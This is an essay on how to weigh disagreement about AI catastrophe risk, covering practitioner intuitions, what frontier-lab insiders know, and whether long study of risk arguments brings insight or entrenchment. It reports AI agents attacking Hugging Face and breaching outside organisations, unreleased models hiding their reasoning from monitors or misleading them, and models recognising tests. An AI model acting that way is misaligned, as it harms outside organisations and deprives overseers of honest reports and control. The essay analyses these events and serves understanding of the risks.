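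Some of their answers about particular tasks look too cautious. VentureBeat reports that the 2023 respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. By September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, people were using AI to answer complex mathematical questions that had been open for decades. Mathematicians may dispute how much of that work meets the survey's wording, but 2045 now looks far too late for publishable theorems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. This bias would normally make the forecasts too early.

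The answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the 2024 survey asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. It is hard to see how machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people for half a century and still be unable to take over every occupation. Portfolio says the people who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. The researchers' sense of when AI will arrive seems nothing like the engineer's sense that a run is about to fail.

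Underestimating progress affects only the first of Growiec and Prettner's four probabilities, the arrival of transformative AI, so it is not the same as underestimating danger. But practitioners have been wrong about how long the limits of AI systems would last, which weakens the argument that AI is safe because present systems are too limited.

### Predicting systems more able than people

Hands-on experience is least informative about how systems that outperform people at nearly everything will behave, because nobody has worked with one. Practitioners have seen many AI failures, but almost all were ones that somebody noticed and could fix. They would have seen this whether or not a later system was going to escape control. If so, the likelihood ratio of their experience is close to 1, and it should hardly change anyone's odds of that happening.

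The feedback may even be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the psychologist Robin Hogarth's story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his intuitions by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. Something similar could happen if training removes the bad behaviour that testers can see and leaves the rest. The testers would grow more confident with each passed test without learning anything about what the system does when it is not being tested.

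Even real incidents do not give clear feedback. In the attack on Hugging Face, LeCun sees agents that followed their instructions inside badly built sandboxes, while a worried researcher sees agents that pursued a goal in a way nobody intended. Both descriptions fit what happened, so each observer can become more confident in the view they already had.

A sceptic could reply that AI systems will not become more able than people overnight. Each generation resembles the last, and practitioners can correct their intuitions as they go, as aircraft engineers learned from slower planes before building faster ones. This is a good reply if progress is gradual and early failures resemble later ones on a smaller scale. Whether they do is a crux between the camps, and experience with the early systems does not settle it. The same limit applies to Hinton and Bengio, who have had no more chance than the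 sceptics to learn to sense whether superhuman systems will be dangerous.

Practitioners can still say a great deal about the individual steps of an argument. If a story about catastrophe assumes something false about how training works, a person who trains models may see the mistake immediately. Xing makes a similar kind of objection from biology when he explains why a virus is hard to make. Such objections can greatly lower the probability of one route to catastrophe, but they lower the total probability of catastrophe by less if there are other routes.

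### Judging an expert whose reasons you cannot follow

A reader who has never trained a model still has to decide how much weight to give LeCun and how much to give Hinton. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a layperson facing this kind of choice can look at how the experts argue with each other, whether other experts agree with them, what qualified judges think of them, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

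A layperson can partly judge this dispute by listening to the arguments, because LeCun and Hinton both give reasons that an outsider can understand. LeCun says that machines need not inherit the urge to dominate, and Hinton says that digital networks can pool what they learn. If one expert answers objections while the other avoids them, that is some evidence that the first is better informed, although, as Goldman recognises, a quick and confident manner may mislead the audience. A layperson cannot use this test to assess a feeling that neither man can put into words.

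Counting experts provides limited evidence. Goldman points out that if a guru's followers would believe whatever he said, their agreement adds nothing to his opinion. Similarly, a second colleague who had spoken to the captain gave Ben little extra evidence. The AI Impacts respondents who had hardly thought about the risks were not following a guru, but they may not have had much insight to add. Credentials do not help us choose between the laureates either, since they shared the same award.

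Interests are easier to find, but people on both sides have them. LeCun has founded a company, AMI Labs, and might suffer if the public turned against AI. Safety researchers may depend on public concern for their funding. TVN24 quotes LeCun as advising people not to listen to chief executives, because they gain from stressing how powerful their products are. Yet he told Forlini that their talk of extinction is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, a wish to sell products is a poor explanation of the extinction warnings.

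Past predictions are probably the best of Goldman's marks, since anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer named. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within about five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. LeCun made the opposite mistake in 2022, when he said that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. These two predictions are a poor sample of either man's record, since critics like to repeat them, but they suggest that a Turing Award doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI.

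### What would show that the intuition reaches catastrophe

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, criticised forecasts of extinction, telling Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable. The feeling that such forecasts are absurd should meet the same standard, and practitioners could test that feeling without waiting for a catastrophe.

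Before a company finishes training a new model, practitioners could record predictions about its behaviour, such as how often it will exceed its instructions, hide a mistake from its testers, or find a way round a restriction. Good forecasters with no hands-on experience would read the same documents and answer the same questions. If the practitioners did better on the questions where the two groups disagreed, that would be evidence that they have a tacit skill in predicting models' behaviour as well as their performance. Comparing sceptical practitioners with worried ones in the same way could provide a reason to trust one group over the other, which their shared experience does not.

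The test would need many questions. Someone who is right 60% of the time gets 27 out of 45, but a guesser does at least that well about one time in eight. Over 400 questions, a guesser would almost never reach 60%.

Tasks at which models already outperform the people testing them would give the most informative results. If the practitioners' advantage held as the models pulled further ahead, it would be more reasonable to extend their intuitions to systems better than us at nearly everything. If it shrank, their intuitions would be least useful for those systems, which are the ones the two camps most need them for. Even practitioners with a strong record would be applying a skill learned on systems that people can switch off to systems that people may not be able to switch off. To justify that, they would have to say which features of present systems will carry over, and outsiders could then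 examine the answer.

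## What people inside frontier laboratories know that outsiders do not

Frontier laboratories are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their employees use each model before anyone else, and they see test results, accidents and plans that the public hears about later or never. Most of this information is easy to put into words, unlike a practitioner's feel for a training run. An insider who has seen an alarming test result is in Ana's position with the barometer reading, and outsiders are in Ben's.

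### How long the public has to wait

News of accidents can come out quickly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) dates OpenAI's public admission to 21 July, so OpenAI's staff knew about a day before the public. OpenAI may have had little choice but to admit it, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. A fuller account of how the agents behaved took until 26 August, when METR, which evaluates AI models, published its investigation.

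Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. At least three months passed between the earliest breach and the announcement. But Anthropic's employees may not have noticed the breaches for much of that time, so the period in which they knew and outsiders did not may have been shorter.

Laboratory staff often have access to a model before the public does. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. OpenAI's staff already had those results, while outsiders could first try a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later, according to the AI commentator Zvi in *AI #195*. Outsiders sometimes hear what a model can do before they can use it. Mills (2026) reported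 in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

Laboratories also measure how much of their own research AI does. In a post of 17 September, Anthropic put the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", under human supervision, at 26% in August and under 1% in February. The public waited between two and seven weeks for the August figure and about seven months for the February one, if Anthropic was already measuring the share then. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so even insiders have reason to treat the numbers with some caution.

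Decisions are harder to date. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, says the company moved the start to January to improve the model's security and alignment, and that Amodei denied that a safety incident was the reason. He announced the delay on 30 November, but a spokesperson had mentioned it to Mills six days earlier. Employees had probably known for some weeks before that.

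Judging from these cases, an insider's advantage on a particular fact seems to last one to three months. That estimate is probably too low, because the sample cannot include facts that the laboratories are still keeping secret. Insiders also keep learning new things, so they stay ahead even as old secrets come out. A three-month lead could matter a great deal to someone estimating the chance of a disaster next year, but it is a small advantage for someone estimating what will happen by 2100.

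### What worried insiders say

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported over 1,200 the next. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. The signatories warned that the companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it, but they did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they want the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing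 down, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

Seventy signatories added comments, which akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier*. Matthew Rahtz, who has spent three years at Google evaluating what AI can do, calls the recent pace of progress a shock. Alex Cloud of Anthropic writes that a year earlier he wrote his own code, but now he gives Claude general instructions and it runs the experiments. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to create common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Employees of rival companies might each have been worried, and even suspected that the others were too, without being sure. The statement made their worry public without revealing any test results.

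In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He thought a group of agents with similar faults but greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage, and worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

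This is probably the best-argued case from any insider, and it depends surprisingly little on secrets. The Hugging Face attack was already public when Amodei wrote, and Anthropic published its 26% figure five days later. The forecast of 6 to 12 months is his own judgement, which he supports by arguing that abilities are growing quickly while the faults remain. An outsider can assess that argument without taking his word for much. If he also has private reasons for the forecast, such as something he has seen in an unreleased model, readers cannot tell from the essay how much difference they made.

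Some insiders have resigned, including Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, signed the July statement and left the company on 8 September. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Hours before Coxon's announcement, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he was not sure (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026).

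Coxon's warning was mainly a forecast. He said he feared what the pressure to race would lead to, but had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. An economist or a historian of industrial accidents might be just as good at predicting how companies behave under that pressure. Coxon's access does help him to establish another claim he made, that models now recognise when people are testing them and that this had become a routine part of the work.

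A single resignation is also weak evidence, however sincere. Suppose a laboratory employs 2,000 researchers who decide independently whether to resign with a public warning. Each has a 1% chance of doing so if the danger is real, and a 0.1% chance if it is not. At least one such resignation is almost certain if the danger is real, but has an 86% chance of happening even if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. Twenty resignations would be very strong evidence, because we should expect only about two if the danger is not real. Newspapers report on the people who leave, but seldom on how many colleagues had the same information and stayed because they were not worried.

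In November, a larger group of more than two dozen sources told Mills that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. This is the kind of evidence outsiders lack. But the sources were anonymous, many of them may have seen the same few tests, and alarmed people have more reason than others to talk to a journalist.

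### The same facts and different conclusions

Mills found that people who know the internal facts disagree, which suggests that those facts are not enough to settle the question. Some of the insiders thought the problems of control could be fixed, and others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Amodei, who can presumably see whatever Anthropic's employees see, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and says he believes that companies can build AI safely.

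Signatories' comments on the July statement vary just as much. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. The 1,134 signatories therefore do not all expect a catastrophe.

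Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is less worried about the pace. In September he implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had held back one of its own models, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, had signed the statement and written that laboratories were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. They may well agree about what Meta's models can do. But Zuckerberg's example concerns whether companies can be trusted to stop when they need to, and Zhao is not obviously better placed than he is to judge that.

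Some of the disagreement may come from insiders seeing different things. The people who signed in July included a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, who may know little more about an unreleased model than a careful reader of the news. Even researchers often know one part of the work well and hear about the rest from colleagues. So an outsider should ask what a particular insider could have seen.

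Insiders can also get different impressions from the same figures. Claude's share of Anthropic's AI research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the speed of its research. Both findings can be true. If the 26% is a share of the time the work would take people, and Claude does its share instantly while the rest takes as long as before, the whole job takes 74% of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to take over at least half the work or help people do the remainder faster. An insider may expect a doubling soon because Claude's share is growing quickly, or see little cause for alarm in today's speed.

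### Who becomes an insider, and what they stand to lose

People's views about AI affect whether they work in these laboratories. Those who expect little from AI are unlikely to apply, and those who are sure it would kill everyone might refuse on principle. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices, and they were probably worried about AI before they had seen anything secret. Anthropic employees made up 533 of the July signatories, nearly half, while only 191 came from Google, a far larger company. This difference may reflect whom each company hires as much as what its employees have learned.

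It helps to know what an insider believed before joining. If a researcher arrived thinking catastrophe had a 20% chance and still thinks so three years later, what she has seen inside has had no net effect on her opinion. If she arrived at 5% and is now at 20%, her odds have gone from 1:19 to 1:4, so she has treated what she learned as evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 5. Some of that evidence may be public, and an outsider has already counted it. But a change of mind is more informative than an estimate alone, and Clark and Amodei both describe such a change.

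Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, says that in ten years of working on AI she has repeatedly been surprised by how fast it advances, no matter how often she has revised her predictions. The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys also kept revising their predictions in one direction, and access to the latest models does not seem to have prevented Chan from making the same mistake.

Financial interests complicate all such testimony. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A company in the lead might gain from rules that stop others catching up. Zvi, an AI commentator, suggests in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also faces pressure in the other direction. On this account, he has to hold that good management and moderate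 caution can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier systems to set an example. So Amodei may have an interest in thinking the danger serious enough to need regulation but not so serious that his company should close.

Employees face similar pressures. After Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, a public warning could reduce the value of its employees' holdings. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the shares first fell below their offer price on the morning Mills published her report. The whole market had dropped sharply around then, so the report may not have caused the fall, but an employee thinking of speaking out would surely notice the timing. Someone known for years of warnings, on the other hand, might be embarrassed to admit that the models had turned out safer than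 expected.

A statement is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker gives something up to make it. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that he still owned shares in OpenAI, which he also accused of acting irresponsibly. In November he pledged to donate his equity. This makes it hard to believe that he was promoting either company. But people can give up a lot of money for a mistaken belief, and the main doubt about his forecast was never whether he was sincere.

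### Which parts of the question internal facts bear on

Growiec and Prettner's formula helps to explain how insiders can share a fact and still disagree about catastrophe. Insiders know most about p₁, the chance that transformative AI arrives within a given period. Suppose two colleagues see the same unreleased model do a month's research unaided, and both raise p₁ from 50% to 90%. If the first colleague puts the other three probabilities at 50% each, her estimate of catastrophe rises from about 19% to about 34%. If the second puts each of them at 1%, as in the illustration for LeCun, his rises from about 0.01% to about 0.02%. The gap between their estimates therefore grows from about 19 to about 34 percentage points, even though both revised p₁ by the same amount.

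Internal tests also bear on p₃, the chance that an AI system's goals clash with human flourishing from the start, but a pass is weaker evidence if the model can recognise the test. Suppose a safe model passes 95% of the time and a dangerous one that does not recognise the test passes 20% of the time. A pass is then nearly five times as likely from a safe model. But if the dangerous model recognises the test nine times in ten, and then passes as often as a safe one, the ratio falls to about 1.1. In that case, the people who run the test are hardly better informed than people who have never seen it. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google made much the same point when he signed in July: "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

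Failures in testing are more informative than passes. If models write misleading accounts of their reasoning, as Mills's sources claim, that is a reason to raise both p₃ and p₄, the chance that nobody can correct a system whose goals later go wrong. A laboratory's security measures and its willingness to delay a model are also relevant to p₄. Insiders have an advantage here, but only regarding present systems and their own company. They learn much less from their access about what governments will do, how rivals abroad will respond to a slowdown, or whether people would hand over important decisions (p₂).

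### What disclosure would settle

Laboratories could end some of these arguments by publishing more. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI released figures in November showing how the perplexity of its models had improved over time, and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower figure is better. If every laboratory published such a series with dates, outsiders could check whether progress really has become drastically faster since the summer, though they would learn nothing about what the models are trying to do.

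Incident reports would be more useful if companies also said how many times they had run the models. Ten escapes in a thousand runs would be far more alarming than ten in a billion. It would also help to know how the rate changes from one model to the next, since one camp expects more capable models to be harder to control and the other expects engineers to learn from their mistakes. Employees could also say how likely they thought a catastrophe was when they joined and how likely they think it is now. They could do this anonymously and without describing any experiments, though a listener would still have to guess how much of the change came from what they learned inside the laboratory.

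The Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how much disagreement would remain if private evidence became public. Within about five weeks of OpenAI's admission, OpenAI and METR had both published detailed accounts, so the evidence was no longer private. Yet the attack alarmed Amodei and left LeCun unworried. They disagree about whether the July events were a small version of something much worse, which nobody at any laboratory has seen.

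## Long study of the risk arguments as insight or as entrenchment

Some of the people who have worried about AI longest believe that ten or twenty years of studying the arguments about how advanced AI could go wrong helps them interpret events like the Hugging Face attack better than others can. They think they have learned something they can't pass on in a summary, while sceptics suspect that the study has mainly made them hard to persuade.

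### What a summary leaves out

Some good arguments take years to understand. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, only a few specialists could check it. They found a serious gap, which Wiles repaired the next year with Richard Taylor's help, and they then accepted the proof. No newspaper summary could have convinced a doubter, even though the repaired proof was sound.

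Computer security is a closer comparison. The designer of a system asks whether it works, while someone who has spent years breaking into such systems asks how an attacker could make it fail. Professionals call this habit the security mindset, and people do not acquire it by reading a list of past break-ins.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) claims something similar for thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task. It gives 43 numbered points about why AGI is likely to kill everyone and why current efforts won't prevent this. Yudkowsky says he had failed several times to write a well-organised version, because readers have different ideas about why humanity would survive and each wants their own answered first. This is a good reason to expect a summary to lose much of the argument's force. If a summary answers five of thirty common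 objections, most readers will find theirs missing.

Yudkowsky also claims an ability that readers cannot get from the list. He writes that he worked these things out "using the null string as input", meaning that nobody had to argue him into them. In his view, reading the list cannot make someone a core alignment researcher, and only a person who could have written it unprompted is his peer. He does not know how to teach this ability, but thinks it is probably related to the security mindset. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's AGI Ruin*, agrees that Yudkowsky has something real, similar to what very good security professionals have, but adds that Yudkowsky may be wrong about some of the dangers.

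Nobody else had published such a list, which Yudkowsky takes as a sign of how rare the ability is. But this is weak evidence that the list is right, since few people would write it whether it contained insights that few could reach or was largely one man's mistake. Security professionals also find out whether they have the security mindset when their attacks succeed or fail. Yudkowsky warns that geniuses from fields with quick feedback may do poorly in fields that have none, but so may anyone who has worked only in fields without feedback.

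His position is also in some tension with his 2007 argument that it is suspicious to believe something for reasons you cannot pass on. He could reply that *AGI Ruin* does pass on the reasons, and that only the ability to discover them is hard to transfer. This reply works as long as he lets readers judge the arguments on their merits and does not take their remaining doubts as proof that they lack that ability.

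If long study brings understanding, people who have done it are not the epistemic peers of people who have not. Thomas Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, defends the steadfast view, but he thinks someone who has examined the evidence hastily should defer to some extent to someone who has examined the same evidence carefully. However, ten years spent studying the risk arguments could make a person more biased as well as better informed.

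Expecting to hold an opinion later is a reason to hold it now only if the later opinion would come from learning the truth. A man about to join a cult may foresee that he will believe its doctrines in a year, but that gives him no reason to believe them today. The same condition applies to a newcomer who reasons that, if nearly everyone who studies the risk arguments for years ends up alarmed, he should be alarmed already. *AGI Ruin* makes a similar argument about optimistic young scientists, who usually discover later how hard their problem is. Yudkowsky argues that with AI the first great failure may leave nobody alive to learn from it, so people who can foresee becoming more pessimistic should do so now.

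### How study could entrench a belief

People who have studied the risk arguments for a long time could be alarmed even if study had taught them nothing. Suppose 100 people take up the subject, and five years later 30 are more worried than when they began, 30 are less worried and 40 have not changed. The less worried have little reason to stay, so 80% of them leave the field, while only 20% of the others do. That leaves 24 who are more worried, 32 who are unchanged and 6 who are less worried. Judging by the people who remain, study would seem to have worried four people for each one it reassured.

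Yudkowsky notices this kind of selection himself, complaining in *AGI Ruin* that the field of AI safety consists of people who chose to work in it anyway, and that most of them pick problems on which they can appear to succeed. Those who stay also have more to lose as time passes, since after fifteen years of warnings, a person's salary, friends and reputation may all depend on the danger being real.

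It is less clear that their community rewards only agreement. LessWrong readers vote on posts, and the highest-scoring post that links to *AGI Ruin*, with 950 points, is Christiano's reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Another critical post, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, has 368. But Christiano is himself concerned about AI catastrophe, and a visitor who thought the whole subject silly might be received less well.

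Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) explains how an honest person with no career at stake could still become entrenched. It starts from a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed set of studies on whether it deters murder. Both groups became more confident in their original views. Each had examined the studies that went against its view more closely than the studies that supported it, and many of the flaws they found were real.

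Suppose there are 20 arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe and 20 that it will not. Half of those on each side contain a flaw, and the arguments are otherwise equally strong. A worried student finds nine of the ten flaws in the sceptics' arguments but only three of the ten in the arguments on her own side. She is left with 17 arguments for catastrophe and 11 against, whereas a reader who found every flaw would be left with ten of each. If the arguments are independent and each one multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5, her surplus of six raises her probability of catastrophe from 10% to about 56%. A sceptic with the opposite bias goes from 10% to about 1%. Both have found real flaws, and both will feel that years of study have confirmed their view.

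Kelly describes a second process of the same kind. When an observation seems to contradict a belief we hold, we look for another explanation, and if we find a plausible one, the observation rightly counts for less. We rarely look as hard when an observation seems to support the belief. Both camps do this in the AI dispute. When a model passes a safety test, a worried researcher may suggest that it recognised the test. When agents break out of a sandbox, a sceptic may suggest that somebody built the sandbox badly. Both explanations deserve to be taken seriously, but a person who only looks for one kind will become steadily more confident whatever happens.

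Kelly thinks it is reasonable to examine evidence against one's view more closely, since scientists also spend more effort on results that their theories cannot explain. He even thinks that people who are unaware of this tendency may be reasonable in the beliefs they end up with. But people who know about it should be less confident of any belief that has probably benefited from it. This applies to veterans of the AI dispute, many of whom have spent years reading about cognitive bias. The worried student cannot tell from her own notes how many flaws she has missed, but she could ask a capable sceptic to go through her 17 surviving arguments.

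### What the surveys can tell us

Field provides the most direct evidence on whether people who know the risk arguments are more worried. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. He asked how well they knew several terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, as had 70% of the academics. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, a figure the paper's abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it.

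The respondents who knew least about AI safety concepts were the least concerned. People familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). "Scalable oversight" refers to ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew the term, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

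The causation could easily run the other way, because people who think a subject is foolish do not read about it. Field surveyed everyone only once, so he could not see whether anyone became more worried after learning the ideas. The correlation is also weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers about whether the risks are overstated. People can also have an idea without knowing its name, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI.

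Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the respondents, and most of them had taken part in the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported Field's survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. This small group could have produced the whole correlation. If safety researchers knew instrumental convergence about two and a half steps better than everyone else on Field's five-step scale, and answers had a typical spread of 1.3 steps, a correlation of about −0.23 would appear even if familiarity made no difference within any profession. A gap of that size is plausible because the term is basic to their work and most other respondents had at most heard of it.

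In a small experiment, Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts: a summary of the case for concern by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, or a news article that did not mention extinction. Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts did not differ significantly in their effects. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. The reading took less than five minutes, so we would expect it to have little effect whether the arguments take years to understand or people have already made up their minds.

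Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tested a longer exposure to the arguments. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, spoke at Harvard about their book for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people present, 89 estimated both before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

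Novices changed their estimates more often than experts did. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised it and 3% lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised it, and two lowered it. Two people are too few to show that experts tend to lower their estimates. If each person who changed their estimate was equally likely to raise or lower it, both would lower it a quarter of the time.

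The event provides little evidence of whether the experts had insight or were entrenched. Experts who already understood an argument would have no reason to change their minds on hearing it again, and those who refused to listen would not change theirs either. The novices also became more confident, by an average of 0.8 on a five-point scale, although an hour of discussion can hardly have made them experts. Greater confidence is therefore poor evidence of understanding.

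Kestin and Soares also found that, before the event, people who knew the arguments well did not give significantly higher estimates than those who knew them less well. This fits poorly with the idea that learning the arguments makes people more alarmed. But everyone had chosen to attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so even the less familiar attendees were probably more worried than most people.

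### People who changed their minds

The processes Kelly describes push people further towards the view they started with. They cannot easily explain why someone would change sides after long study, so such cases are worth looking for.

When Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, he wanted to build superhuman AI as soon as possible, because he thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good. Within a few years he had concluded that it would not. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the institute in 2012. In 2016 he wrote that he had changed his mind and now thought the risks of advanced AI were very important.

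Others who know the risk arguments well doubt them to some degree. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, examined the classic arguments for several years and said in a 2020 interview that they had serious gaps, though he still wanted more people to work on the problem. Quintin Pope, who wrote the objections on LessWrong, has done alignment research himself, and in 2023 he and Nora Belrose argued that AI is easy to control and put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 1%. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, has also known the risk arguments for many years. In *Why "everyone dies" gets AGI all wrong*, he writes that he remains convinced that "the most important work isn't stopping AGI".

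A change of mind is more informative when it goes against the opinion of the people around you. Karnofsky got to know many people who were worried about AI in the years before he became worried himself, so social influence may explain part of his change. It explains Garfinkel's doubts less well, since many of his colleagues were worried. But we cannot infer from a few well-known cases how often people move in each direction, and people who lose interest in the subject do not usually publish their reasons.

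Long study has not brought people worried about AI catastrophe into agreement with one another either. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, while Yudkowsky's recorded estimate of the chance of doom is above 95%. If we ignore the difference between takeover and doom, either of them would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 70 to reach the other's estimate. Both may still have learned a great deal about the arguments from their years of study.

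### Whether AI risk is a cognitive island

An outsider may have no way to find out which of these people understands the subject. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a cognitive island if only an expert in it can recognise the other experts. Such a field has no test whose result an outsider can judge, as anyone can judge whether a mechanic has fixed a car, and no link to another field with such a test. Most people cannot tell good particle physics from bad, but it is not an island, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that their reactors work. Nguyen thinks that ethics and the appreciation of art may be true islands.

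A novice on an island has to choose guides using the same judgement that needs guidance. Someone who already finds talk of extinction plausible may choose Yudkowsky, and someone who finds it silly may choose LeCun. Each will then learn from that guide whom else to trust, and will become more confident. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber and argues that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. He thinks expert advice can still help novices on an island if their judgement is already fairly good, because they can find advisers who improve it, but those with bad judgement will probably find advisers who make it worse.

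In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that the field of alignment research cannot recognise real progress, that geniuses from other fields could not tell good work from bad, and that funders could not either unless he stood over them and evaluated everything. If he is right, outsiders have hardly any way to check whether he should be the evaluator.

But some parts of the subject are linked to fields that outsiders can check. For example, Christiano and other alignment researchers helped to develop a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, and companies have used it to make chatbots more useful. An outsider can see that the chatbots work, and so has some reason to trust these researchers about training. That success does not support every claim they make, because the chatbots would work just as well if superhuman AI posed no danger. People can also check arguments that depend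 on how models behave in tests, but nobody can yet check claims about what the first superhuman system will do. Nguyen calls fields that are hard to check but not fully isolated "cognitive swamps", a term that seems to suit AI risk better than "island".

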